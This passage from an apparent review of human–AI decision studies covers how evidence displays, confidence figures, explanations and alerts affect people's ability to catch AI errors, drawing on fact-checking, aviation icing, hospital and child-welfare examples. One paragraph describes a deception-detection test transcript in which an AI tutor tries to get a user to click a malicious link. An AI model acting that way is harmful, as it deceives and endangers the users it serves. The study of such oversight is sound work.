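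This division of labour works only if the AI's confidence is low when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested it in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 952 questions about science, long texts, facts and deceptive behaviour. The best version raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. On the deception questions, where people read transcripts to decide whether an AI assistant was acting suspiciously, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. If supervisors saw evidence only for cases where the AI had low confidence, they would never examine its confident mistakes.

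### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues later ran another wave with the same pool of raters, who by then had more fact-checking experience. Unaided accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Showing raters the evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly. Showing them the full output, including reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered it to 70.0%.

One explanation is that practised raters could find good evidence on their own, so the assistant's quotations added little. Its verdicts were still right only 60.5% of the time on these sentences, so following them could reduce raters' accuracy more as the raters improved. The same full output without the confidence figure had no significant effect, so the figure may have made a weak verdict more persuasive.

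This was not a controlled test of practice, because raters could take part in several conditions and those who stayed in the pool may have been better from the start. Some raters had also worked on fact-checking tasks for other teams. Every wave drew on the same sentences, so a rater might have seen a sentence before.

The later wave also changes how to interpret the 91.3%. When the AI decided the confident cases and people decided the rest, majority votes from unaided raters now gave 90.3% accuracy, and votes from raters with evidence gave 90.5%. Practised, unaided raters therefore achieved about half of the two-point gain that evidence had seemed to offer, and evidence now added almost nothing. So a display that a hospital tests on new staff may not suit the same staff a year later.

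### Two suggested answers instead of one

Xu and colleagues also tested a display that showed 46 participants the AI's two most likely answers to each question, with a short explanation of each. The comparison covers 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. It got 46 of them right and 76 wrong.

| Study and display | AI right: unaided, then assisted | AI wrong: unaided, then assisted |
|---|---|---|
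| Jain and colleagues, evidence only | 71.3%, then 79.3% | 61.5%, then 64.0% |
| Jain and colleagues, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 71.3%, then 86% | 61.5%, then about 45% |
| Xu and colleagues, two answers with explanations | 43.5%, then 60.9% | 19.3%, then 24.6% |

The two suggestions helped about as much as the single explained verdict when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people did slightly better rather than worse, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

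Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe the pattern as overreliance. When the AI's main answer was wrong, people adopted an AI suggestion 61% of the time and were correct in only 22% of those cases. People who rejected the suggestions were correct 28.9% of the time. But participants chose when to follow the AI, and they may have done so on the hardest questions. Under the strict definition there was no overreliance, because people did no worse than they would have unaided.

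The difference from the DeepMind result probably has two causes. Unaided people answered only about a fifth of these questions correctly, so there were few correct answers for a bad suggestion to change. A second suggestion can also be right when the AI's top answer is wrong, whereas a wrong verdict on a true-or-false question gives the person only the wrong answer.

Twenty of the questions were factual and required web searches, which made them the closest to the DeepMind task. The majority answer was correct on 9 of them when participants worked unaided and on 6 when they had suggestions. The AI also got 6 right. However, the share of individual answers that were correct rose from 31.7% to 36.7% with suggestions. Twenty questions are too few for either change to mean much.

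Xu and colleagues then read through the questions and found that suggestions had helped most when they were easy to check, for instance when they pointed to one idea in a long story that the reader could then look up. Suggestions did harm on some questions about humour or deeply nested logical expressions, where people seem to have trusted the AI too much, and on tedious problems, where people seem to have used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut. Results in the alarm experiments also depended on how much effort a cross-check took.

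Another of their methods shows a risk of letting an AI choose what people look at. The AI broke each question into smaller ones, answered those it felt sure of, passed the others to a person, and combined the answers. On 17 transcripts that tested for deception, every final answer was wrong, whereas the majority answer from people working without AI help had been right on 9. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI broke this case into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and cats, and none about the tutor's behaviour.

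That condition differs from an evidence display because people supplied parts of an answer and did not make the final judgement. But quotations can fail in the same way if the AI has misunderstood what the supervisor needs to know, because it may select accurate facts about the wrong thing.

### Explanations with the evidence one click away

The DeepMind experiment suggests that explaining the AI's verdict discourages people from using the evidence beside it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports less harm in a similar situation.

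The 208 participants each judged eight claims taken from professional fact-checking sites. An AI gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty, and participants could open two evidence documents on the same page. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third saw no explanation. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

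| Group | Used the AI's prediction when right | Used it when wrong | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the AI's prediction, whether it was right or wrong, but explanations reduced how much evidence people opened. Some participants wrote that they compared the explanation with the documents and noticed when the AI had misread them. These explanations quoted specific passages, which may have helped readers find the part to check.

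Every group saw a verdict and could open the evidence, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without the verdict or worse without the evidence. It shows only that adding an explanation didn't measurably increase overreliance when people had a verdict and could easily reach the evidence, though they still accepted wrong predictions more than a third of the time.

Ease of access probably mattered. Almost two-thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues review, people followed only about 10% to 28% of the links to evidence on other websites. If a hospital system takes several clicks to show a lactate result, staff may behave more like the people in those earlier studies.

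The question people are asked also affects where they look. In a pilot, the researchers asked whether each claim was true or false, and participants concentrated on the evidence and neglected the AI's output. To study reactions to the AI, the researchers instead asked whether to use its prediction, and added a five-minute limit. Likewise, a nurse may focus on the AI if she has to "accept or dismiss" an alert on a form, and on the patient if she has to enter what is wrong with the patient.

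People can also trust evidence for poor reasons. When Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, some participants trusted documents because they contained statistics. People who trusted the AI more tended to use the evidence less, so those most at risk of following a bad verdict may be the least likely to check it.

### When a model's workings hide its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) found that letting people see how an AI reached its result could make them worse at catching its errors.

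Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with the help of a simple statistical model. Some saw only the facts about each flat and the model's prediction. Others also saw how much each fact, such as the number of bathrooms, contributed to the predicted price. Everyone saw the same predictions.

People who could see how a model with few inputs worked were better at anticipating its predictions, which suggests that they understood it. But they were worse at correcting its large mistakes. In a typical test, the model priced a small flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Participants who saw only the prediction gave estimates further from it than those who could see the calculation.

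The researchers attribute this to information overload, with the extra numbers distracting participants from the strange fact that a one-bedroom flat had three bathrooms. When they pointed out such oddities in a follow-up, the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings largely disappeared. Participants could correct the model once they noticed the problem.

This result goes against the idea that more information helps people catch errors, but it fits the DeepMind results. A model's workings only add detail about its verdict. The supervisor can see how much weight the model gave to three bathrooms, but not that having three bathrooms makes the flat unlike those the model handles well. Evidence could overload people too, as the unselected search results did. A small amount of relevant evidence that stands out on the screen seems to help.

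### The same accuracy with a lower threshold

The studies so far mostly measured accuracy. A verdict can also change how much evidence people require without changing how many answers they get right. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) looked for this effect among 290 people in the UK.

Participants saw 16 words, some of them misleading clues, and judged whether a proposed theme was present among them. The AI's outputs, which the researchers had prepared with GPT-4, were right 70% of the time. Participants completed ten practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds without it.

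One group worked without AI. Three groups received a recommendation: one saw it alone, one saw it with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and one had tools to explore alternatives. The fifth group had "hypothesis-driven" support, which let them explore the evidence and its uncertainty but never recommended an answer.

| Support | Change in the criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
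| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Hypothesis-driven support | −0.09, not significant |

All three kinds of recommendation lowered the criterion, which is the amount of evidence people needed before saying that a theme was present. The recommendation with an explanation had the largest estimated effect. With hypothesis-driven support, the criterion was about the same as without AI. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups.

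Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. They imagine a forensic analyst who accuses more innocent people because the AI has made her more inclined to see a match. But a lower criterion is not always a mistake. In the paper's statistical model, unaided participants were very reluctant to say a theme was present, so a small shift could have corrected excess caution. Even the ideal supervisor in the two-observer model shifts her criterion in response to advice. A single average for each group cannot distinguish a sensible response to good advice from too much trust in bad advice.

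The study is nonetheless a second sign that people's own standards change less when the AI's verdict is withheld. Decisions also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds with hypothesis-driven support compared with 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation.

Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices, because participants who knew more about the task were better at detecting themes but did not have a different criterion. All the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about a doctor with 20 years of experience. Still, it is a reason not to assume that skill at a task also protects people from the influence of a recommendation.

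### Judging before seeing the AI's output

A designer can also keep the verdict but delay it until the supervisor has made her own judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people who chose ingredients to make meals healthier. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to wait for the suggestion or click to request it.

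The researchers called these designs cognitive forcing because they push people to think before they accept an answer. Together, they reduced overreliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who generally enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of animals with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording a provisional opinion did not lengthen the task.

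In signal detection terms, the radiologists' result looks like a change in criterion. They became more willing to reject the AI's output in general, which catches more errors but also discards more good advice. Judging first is therefore most attractive where the person is at least as good as the AI, and can make decisions worse where the AI is much better. The evidence display at DeepMind instead improved raters' ability to tell good advice from errors.

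Newer work points to the same drawback, although less directly. Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* also answered first, and they gained much less from the AI than an ideal person would, but the experiment does not show how much of the shortfall came from answering first. Xu and colleagues found 20 questions on which one of the AI's two suggestions was correct but most participants still chose a wrong answer. Some of these questions involved long texts, and the researchers suspect that people had already formed a firm opinion from their own reading. On others, the correct answer was often the AI's second suggestion, and people seemed to fix on the first.

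Early impressions can anchor people, whether they come from the AI or from the people themselves. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants answer before seeing the AI's advice, so their results may understate overreliance in workplaces where the AI's output appears first.

A display could combine the two approaches by showing a supervisor a few pieces of selected evidence, asking her to record a provisional judgement, and only then showing the verdict. The AI's reasoning could not influence her first reading of the evidence, and a disagreement with the verdict would give her a reason to look again. None of these experiments tested that sequence.

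Withholding the AI's verdict until people have formed their own opinion would suit some jobs better than others. A radiologist opens every X-ray anyway and can write down an opinion before seeing the AI's. A nurse often starts to consider sepsis only because an alert has sounded, so she already knows the AI's verdict.

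## Simulator and display studies with pilots, doctors and nurses

Most of the experiments so far used students or members of the public. Pilots, doctors and nurses have years of training, and their mistakes can kill people. Researchers therefore test them in simulators or with invented patients, where an AI can be wrong without harming anyone.

### Ice on the wings or on the tail

Ice changes how an aircraft flies, but pilots find the change hard to sense. In October 1994, an American Eagle airliner rolled out of control in icing conditions near Roselawn, Indiana, and crashed. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports that the airliner's flight recorder stored 96 kinds of measurement. These helped investigators find the cause, but the crew had no access to them during the flight.

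Bragg and colleagues were developing an AI to fill this gap. A neural network would use the aircraft's speed, its angle to the airflow, the positions of its control surfaces and the forces on them to rate the severity of the icing as a single number. They also wanted it to locate the ice, because the right response depends on where it is. If the wing stalls (suddenly loses lift), the pilot should push the nose down and add power. Pushing the nose down makes a tail stall worse, so in that case the pilot should pull back and reduce the flaps.

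*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared two ways of presenting an AI's output about ice on an aircraft. A status display showed where the ice was, and a command display showed what to do about it. Nine commercial pilots used each display, and another nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. The aid was right 70% of the time.

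Bragg and colleagues report how often the pilots stalled. The figures for pilots with an aid do not separate the two displays.

| Information from the aid | Stalls |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

The simulator shook the airframe or the controls as real ice would, so pilots had some evidence of icing that didn't depend on the display. Pilots who also had a wrong display stalled far more often than pilots who had only this evidence, which is overreliance in the strict sense.

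If these rates applied to every approach, an aid that is right 70% of the time would lead to stalls in about 39% of approaches, more than with no aid. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to do as well as no aid. This rough estimate is well above the 70% threshold that Wickens and Dixon found in their meta-analysis of imperfect automation. One reason may be that wrong information about ice can lead a pilot to do something dangerous, while a false alarm in a laboratory task often leads only to an unnecessary check.

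Status and command displays both helped when their information was right and did harm when it was wrong. Wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command and when the pilot was unfamiliar with the type of icing. Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be the better choice in aviation, medicine and other high-risk fields unless the aid is always right.

Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, suggest that a command display may be better when a pilot has to act immediately, even if the display is sometimes wrong, and a status display may be better when there is more time or a wrong action would be very harmful. This advice can be hard to apply to icing, because a stall leaves little time and the wrong response can be disastrous.

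A status display such as "ice on the tail" gives the pilot the AI's conclusion but not the measurements behind it. That may be why even the status display did harm when it was wrong, while quotations shown to fact-checkers without a verdict did no detectable harm.

### Showing pilots when the aid is unsure

Designers can also show pilots when the aid is more likely to be wrong. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches with a neural-network icing aid. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated measure of its confidence. According to Taylor's slides on trust in automation, this display showed both the current confidence and how it had changed over time.

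Pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls. They were also better at judging the aid's accuracy and more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working. A pilot who has followed a wrong display can still recover this way if they notice soon enough that the aircraft isn't responding as expected. Knowing that the aid was unsure may make it easier to consider the opposite response.

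The result fits the theory that confidence helps people catch errors only if it is lower when the AI is wrong. That may be harder to achieve in real flight than in a simulator. Bragg and colleagues tested their neural network in simulations, and only 0.31% of its estimates of icing severity were off by more than 1% of the difference between a clean aircraft and a typically iced one. But this accuracy depended mainly on a precise model of the forces on the control surfaces, which might not be available in practice. A confidence figure based on such simulations could therefore be too high in real weather.

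It is also unclear whether pilots need to see the AI's confidence all the time. Taylor cites a 2020 experiment by Okamura and Yamada in which any cue about how far to trust an AI worked better than none. Their guideline is to show such cues only when a person's trust clearly needs correcting. Pilots would then have less to read, but the system would have to detect misplaced trust before they acted on it.

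### How much of the decision the machine takes over

Researchers often divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On a hospital ward, a machine could draw attention to abnormal vital signs, diagnose sepsis, recommend an antibiotic and operate the pump that delivers it. The degree of automation rises with the number of stages a machine covers and the share of the work it does in each. A status display stops at analysis, while a command display also chooses the action.

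A meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested what happens as the degree of automation rises. For each experiment, it ranked the systems from least to most automated, ranked the results the same way, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings matched perfectly, and −1 means one was the reverse of the other.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
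|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tends to improve routine work but leaves people less able to take over when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. The correlations measure how consistent the pattern is, but not how large the differences are.

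The trade-off was sharpest in the six experiments comparing systems that analyse information with systems that choose an action. The correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with manual performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. A likely explanation is that people who choose their own actions stay more aware of what is happening.

However, only two of those six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 rests on very little evidence. A breakdown also differs from a wrong verdict, because people know they have to take over when automation stops working, but they first have to notice that an AI's diagnosis is wrong.

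The measure of awareness is more relevant to catching AI errors because, in some experiments, it included how often people followed wrong advice or failed to act when the automation missed something. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments that measured it, stayed the same in four and rose in two. Six experiments increased automation from analysis to action. Three of them measured awareness, which fell in one and did not change in the other two.

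The meta-analysis therefore only modestly supports the idea that people catch fewer errors when an AI recommends an action. Sarter and Schroeder's comparison of wrong status displays with wrong commands is more direct evidence. Their experiment was one of the 18 in the meta-analysis, but it contributed only to the figures for routine performance.

In a reply to fellow researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning discuss the meta-analysis and doubt that experiments of this kind can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable, so researchers should derive design principles from observations. Three of the 18 experiments did use experts in realistic simulations. The trade-off did not seem to depend on experience, but three experiments are too few to rule out a difference.

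### Where a binary alert falls on this scale

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* places alarms at the analysis stage. A general warning light has a low degree of automation, an alarm that identifies the problem has a higher degree, and a system that also advises a response has the highest of the three. A sepsis alert belongs in the middle group and automates analysis, which is safer than automating action.

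A sepsis risk score belongs to the same stage because it also describes the patient's condition without recommending a treatment. The scale ranks machines by how much of the work they do, not by how much of their information reaches the supervisor, so it can't show whether an alert or a score is better.

A hospital's rules can also turn an alert into a command without any change to the software. If staff must start antibiotics after every sepsis alert, the alert is in effect an order to treat. If they must examine the patient first, the same alert only directs their attention, and they still choose the treatment.

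In the loan experiment, the most successful alert's threshold was the score at which the AI would have switched from denying a loan to approving it, so the specialists received something very close to a recommendation. An alert with a much lower threshold, meant to prompt a check, leaves more of the decision to the supervisor.

### Pop-up alerts and a permanent display

Hospital software often uses pop-up alerts to warn doctors about unnecessary scans, but doctors tend to dismiss them because so many are false. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Alerts and Dynamically Annotated Visualizations (DAVs)*, Rayo, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2015) tested an alternative that stayed on the screen without interrupting the doctor and varied in how strongly it advised for or against a scan.

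Researchers randomly assigned 20 physicians to receive guidance through either pop-up alerts or a permanent display. The physicians decided which scans to order for 11 simulated patients. With the pop-up alerts, 34% of orders were inappropriate, compared with 18% with the permanent display.

Several features of the permanent display could explain this difference. It avoided interruptions and, much like a graded alarm, distinguished strong advice from weak. Physicians also found it easier to understand and rated it higher for clinical relevance and for how clearly it showed the basis of its guidance. A pop-up with the same details might have done nearly as well.

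Some of the guidance was ambiguous or based on inaccurate information. Physicians preferred the permanent display for every patient, especially when the guidance had these problems. This preference is encouraging, but it does not show that the display helped them catch errors, because they could like it and still follow incorrect guidance. The number of inappropriate orders does not show this either, because it would also fall if physicians accepted good advice more often.

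A display that never interrupts can also go unnoticed. Bragg and colleagues describe a survey of 386 airline pilots in which 93% said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots look for ice only if they suspect it, and they can't always see the tail. Similarly, a nurse who doesn't suspect sepsis may have no reason to look at a risk display in the corner of the screen.

Bragg and colleagues therefore designed a cockpit display that combined the two approaches. A strip of light across the pilot's field of view would draw attention to a change in icing, and permanent displays would show where the ice was, how it had developed over time and how reliable the system currently was. In a separate simulator study with 24 pilots, the team used vibrations on the skin to signal the onset, location and severity of icing, and found this promising. Vibration can attract a pilot's attention without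 adding to a crowded instrument panel.

### What clinicians ask for

In *Be Really Careful about That* (2025), Butler, Doubleday and colleagues interviewed seven physicians and eight nurses about early warning scores, which estimate the risk that a hospital patient will get worse. The researchers showed them mock-up screens based on anonymised patient data. Some listed many patients with their scores, and others showed one patient's score and vital signs over time.

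Many of the clinicians' comments were about the trend and the patient's circumstances, which a bare alert leaves out. One physician said that an upward arrow would draw their attention, but a high score that was falling probably would not. A nurse pointed out that existing illnesses can inflate a score, so a rapid response team still has to look into the patient's background.

Another physician described a doctor who sent a patient home without knowing that the patient was receiving extra oxygen. The recorded oxygen level looked normal only because of the extra oxygen. The hospital's emergency department later added the amount of oxygen each patient receives to its display. The missing information was evidence rather than more detail about a score.

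The clinicians disagreed about how much detail they needed. One physician thought a rough indication of how much each factor contributed to the score would be enough for most people. Another saw little use in a long list that ended with factors such as chloride, which would not change the treatment. A nurse wanted to see the actual values because staff can correct, for example, a critically low potassium level.

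The interviews also suggest that naming a single disease can be dangerous. A nurse recalled deaths among patients whom staff had treated for sepsis but who turned out to have heart failure, and wondered whether a separate heart failure score would have caught it. Chen and colleagues model a similar problem, in which advice about one condition discourages people from distinguishing between others.

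The interviews recorded participants' preferences and memories, and the study did not measure whether the displays helped anyone detect a deteriorating patient or a wrong score. Interviews are better at revealing what a display lacks than at showing whether adding it would improve decisions. Butler and colleagues also recruited through recommendations from clinical leaders, so the participants may have been unusually interested in such tools.

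### What a trend can add, and what it costs

In theory, showing a trend could help people catch the hardest errors to spot, which are the patients the AI has missed. At noon, the woman in the first example was still below the alert threshold, so a binary alert would have shown a nurse nothing unusual, but a trend could have shown that her score had more than doubled since 8 am.

A trend can also help identify the cause of a change. In simulations by Bragg and colleagues, a microburst (a short, violent downdraught) changed an aircraft's speed and angle to the airflow much faster than ice did. The rate of change would therefore distinguish the two, even if a single reading looked the same.

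Long waves in the air, with 8 to 24 kilometres between crests, are harder to tell apart from ice because they can reduce an aircraft's performance in much the same way. The effect of ice also depends on how the aircraft is flying. Over five minutes of simulated icing, the aircraft's angle to the airflow rose by 1.2 degrees in level flight and 1.6 degrees in a holding turn. A pilot who saw only the larger rise might think the ice was forming faster.

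On a ward, some scores will rise by chance. Four different readings can occur in 24 orders, and in one of these each reading is higher than the last. If stable patients' scores vary randomly from one reading to the next, one stable patient in 24 would therefore appear to be getting steadily worse.

On the invented ward from the first section, 855 healthy patients and 10 septic ones have no alert. About 36 of the healthy patients would have a rising score by chance. Suppose 6 of the 10 septic patients also have a rising score, and a nurse opens the chart of everyone whose score is rising.

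| Search among patients without an alert | Charts opened | Total time | Septic patients found | Time per septic patient found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open every chart | 865 | 72 hours | 10 | About 7 hours |
| Look at every trend, then open the charts of rising scores | 42 | 4.7 hours | 6 | 47 minutes |

The times assume that checking a trend takes five seconds and reviewing a chart takes five minutes. Under these assumptions, trends make the search for missed patients about nine times as efficient, although only one in seven patients with a rising score has sepsis. The benefit depends heavily on how many missed patients have rising scores. A patient whose score stays at 12 because the AI lacks the relevant measurement would be as hard to find as without trends.

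A nurse who keeps looking will also see more false patterns. A day of hourly readings contains 21 overlapping sets of four, so under the same assumption a stable patient would show almost one steady rise a day on average. Real scores are less random, because successive readings often share the same laboratory results. A hospital could ignore small rises or have the software flag only large ones, but that flag would be another binary alert, with its own threshold, false alarms and misses.

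A falling risk score can also mislead. If a patient's oxygen level drops and staff give him more oxygen, the level may return to normal. A score that includes the oxygen level but not the extra supply would then fall, even though the patient now needs more help to breathe. The physician who would pay less attention to a high score that is falling might then turn to someone else. The raw vital signs would reveal the problem only if the display also showed the oxygen supply.

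Trend displays take time to read, but they can save time if staff would otherwise have to assemble the trends themselves. One physician told Butler and colleagues about arriving an hour early every morning as a medical student to write down patients' vital signs and trends from the past 24 hours. The most useful period varies by setting. Another physician wanted about three days of data in intensive care but only about eight hours in an emergency department. A display that shows the wrong period could hide a recent change or make an old one look new.

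New displays also require training. One nurse said that many new colleagues were still learning to get through the day and had little capacity left to think critically about patients. A physician warned against using colours that differed from those in the existing record system, because doctors would not stop to reinterpret them under stress. Even experienced staff may therefore misread a new display at first.

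The icing experiment by McGuirl and Sarter does not show how much of the benefit came from seeing a trend, because pilots saw the aid's current confidence and its history together. The trend was also in the aid's confidence, which is different from a trend in a patient's vital signs. To measure how much trends help nurses catch AI errors on a ward, researchers would need to give nurses the same patients and the same wrong scores, but show the history to only half the nurses.

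## Observations of alerts and scores in use

Hospitals would not deliberately show nurses wrong scores to test whether they noticed, so evidence about AI errors in real work often depends on accidents. At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault produced wrong risk scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared how workers responded to the wrong scores and the right ones in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

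### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Hotline workers take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. From August 2016, most calls came with a score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model computed from the county's records on the family. A higher score meant a higher chance that the authorities would remove a child from the home or that someone would report the family again. If the score for removal reached 18, workers also saw a binary alert, a "mandatory" flag, and needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

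The fault was in the database queries that supplied the model's inputs. Some returned a zero where the records held a different value, so the model worked from an incomplete history. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores from corrected data. Most of the scores workers had seen were right or nearly right, but some were more than 12 points too low.

| What workers saw | Share they investigated |
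|---|---|
| Mandatory flag, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory flag that the correct score did not justify | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

Workers followed unjustified flags less often than flags in general, and they sent investigators to many families whose scores were too low. The investigators' findings support those decisions. Among visited families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

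Workers seem to have been better at correcting low scores than high ones. They overturned 43% of the unjustified flags, but they also declined to investigate 29% of the families whose correct score was high enough for a flag, a rate that hardly varied with the score displayed. These figures give a d′ of about 0.4 for telling wrong flags from right ones. The same calculation gives about 0.8 for scores of 11 to 15, where workers could reject a low score by sending an investigator. Workers needed the supervisor's approval only to reject a flag, which may explain part of the gap. The low scores may also have been further from the correct ones.

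It is unclear how much the wrong flags changed workers' decisions. Before the county introduced the tool, workers investigated about 45% of all reports and 58% of those that would have qualified for a flag. They might therefore have investigated nearly as many of the wrongly flagged families without any score.

The study also doesn't establish that the score format led workers to make the corrections. Workers could open the family's records, which still held the right values, and they knew what the caller had said. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both the access to records and the experience mattered. No group of workers saw the flag without the score, so the study can't show which display was better.

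Workers may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. Someone who reads the records and gives the score only some weight will tend to make decisions that fit the correct score, even without noticing the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but also that they might have trusted those inputs and stopped opening the records.

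The study covers only one kind of error, in which the model received incorrect data and the supervisor could look up the correct data. It doesn't show whether workers could correct a model that had all the right data and was still wrong about a family.

### A randomised trial of a similar score

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether a similar score improved decisions in another US county. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to discuss new reports, using the account of the call and the family's records. For a random selection of the 4,681 cases in the trial, they could also open a score from 1 to 20 that estimated a child's risk of entering foster care. They opened it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

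Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although teams investigated the same share of cases overall. The teams achieved this by shifting investigations towards children who were being harmed and away from those in better health. They did not do so by following the score, because they investigated no more of the high-scoring children than before.

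The score summarised a family's history, and notes from the meetings suggest that teams that had it paid more attention to what it left out, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed. This may explain the gains, which were largest in complex cases. If so, the compact output helped people partly by leaving them more time for the evidence.

Both groups had the raw data, so the trial measured the value of adding a score to it. A binary alert might have helped as much. Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the score made better decisions than would have resulted from following the score alone. They had to infer this from the data because the county could not legally let an algorithm decide.

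### Air traffic controllers and conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers get a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will soon fly too close together. After several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked for a study of these alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) compared 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings with recordings of what controllers said and did.

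At centres that handle aircraft between airports, controllers did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts or 91% of the altitude warnings. At facilities nearer to airports, the figures were 44% and 61%. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, such as aircraft flying closer together than the rules allow, so the low response rates may not indicate a severe cry-wolf effect. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they acted before the alert in 67% of cases. About a third of the conflict alerts were so brief that the controller must already have dealt with the problem, or it had resolved itself.

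Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of the conflict alerts were unnecessary. The software had applied its rules correctly, but these alerts gave controllers no useful information.

The absence of errors is only partly reassuring. The sample contained between 270 and 380 unanswered conflict alerts. If one in 500 such alerts led to an error, a sample this size would still have a roughly even chance of containing no errors.

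*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for the cry-wolf effect more directly. It used radar tracks from around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities, where 47% of alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss true alerts or respond late to them more often, and their aircraft did not lose separation more often. With only five facilities to compare, the study could have detected only a strong effect. But these controllers, too, often acted before the alert.

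In *ATC Signaling Systems*, a review for the FAA, Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020) attribute this result to controllers' professionalism and constant engagement with their task. They also mention a suggestion that false alerts may sometimes make controllers more aware of the traffic. Rice also co-wrote the radar study, so the review is not an independent judgement of it. But the review also cites an experiment by Rovira and Parasuraman in which false alarms and misses both seriously harmed controllers' performance.

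The radar display probably protects controllers. Unlike the students in the chemical plant, who had only the alarm to go on, controllers watch the traffic all the time, so they don't need an alert to start looking or the absence of one to know that all is well. They also have information that the software lacks. If two aircraft are converging but one is about to turn towards its runway, the alert is useless to the controller who planned the turn.

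This makes the alert a backup for the rare conflict that a controller has overlooked. Neither study shows how effective that backup is, because a controller who responded after an alert may already have been preparing to do so.

People may also tolerate only so many false alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* reports on 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African airspace. Experts judged 313 of them to be false, partly because the system combined aircraft positions from different sensors inaccurately. Two true alerts in almost a year are probably too few to keep controllers in the habit of responding.

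### Sepsis and deterioration alerts

Nurses cannot watch every patient as controllers watch aircraft, but they can draw on their own observations. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* notes that common warning scores on adult wards often detect fewer than a quarter of emergencies, partly because measurements reach the record late or inconsistently. Clinicians often notice subtle signs of deterioration before the scores detect it.

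In other settings, software detects more emergencies than clinicians do. *P-WIN deployment* describes a test in a children's intensive care unit from January to April 2026, in which 1,005 patients had 99 emergencies, such as resuscitations. A new machine-learning alert detected 73% of them at least an hour in advance, compared with 39% for an older automatic tool and 23% for clinicians' own group assessments. These percentages measure how often each method gave a warning, but not what staff would do when the new alert was wrong.

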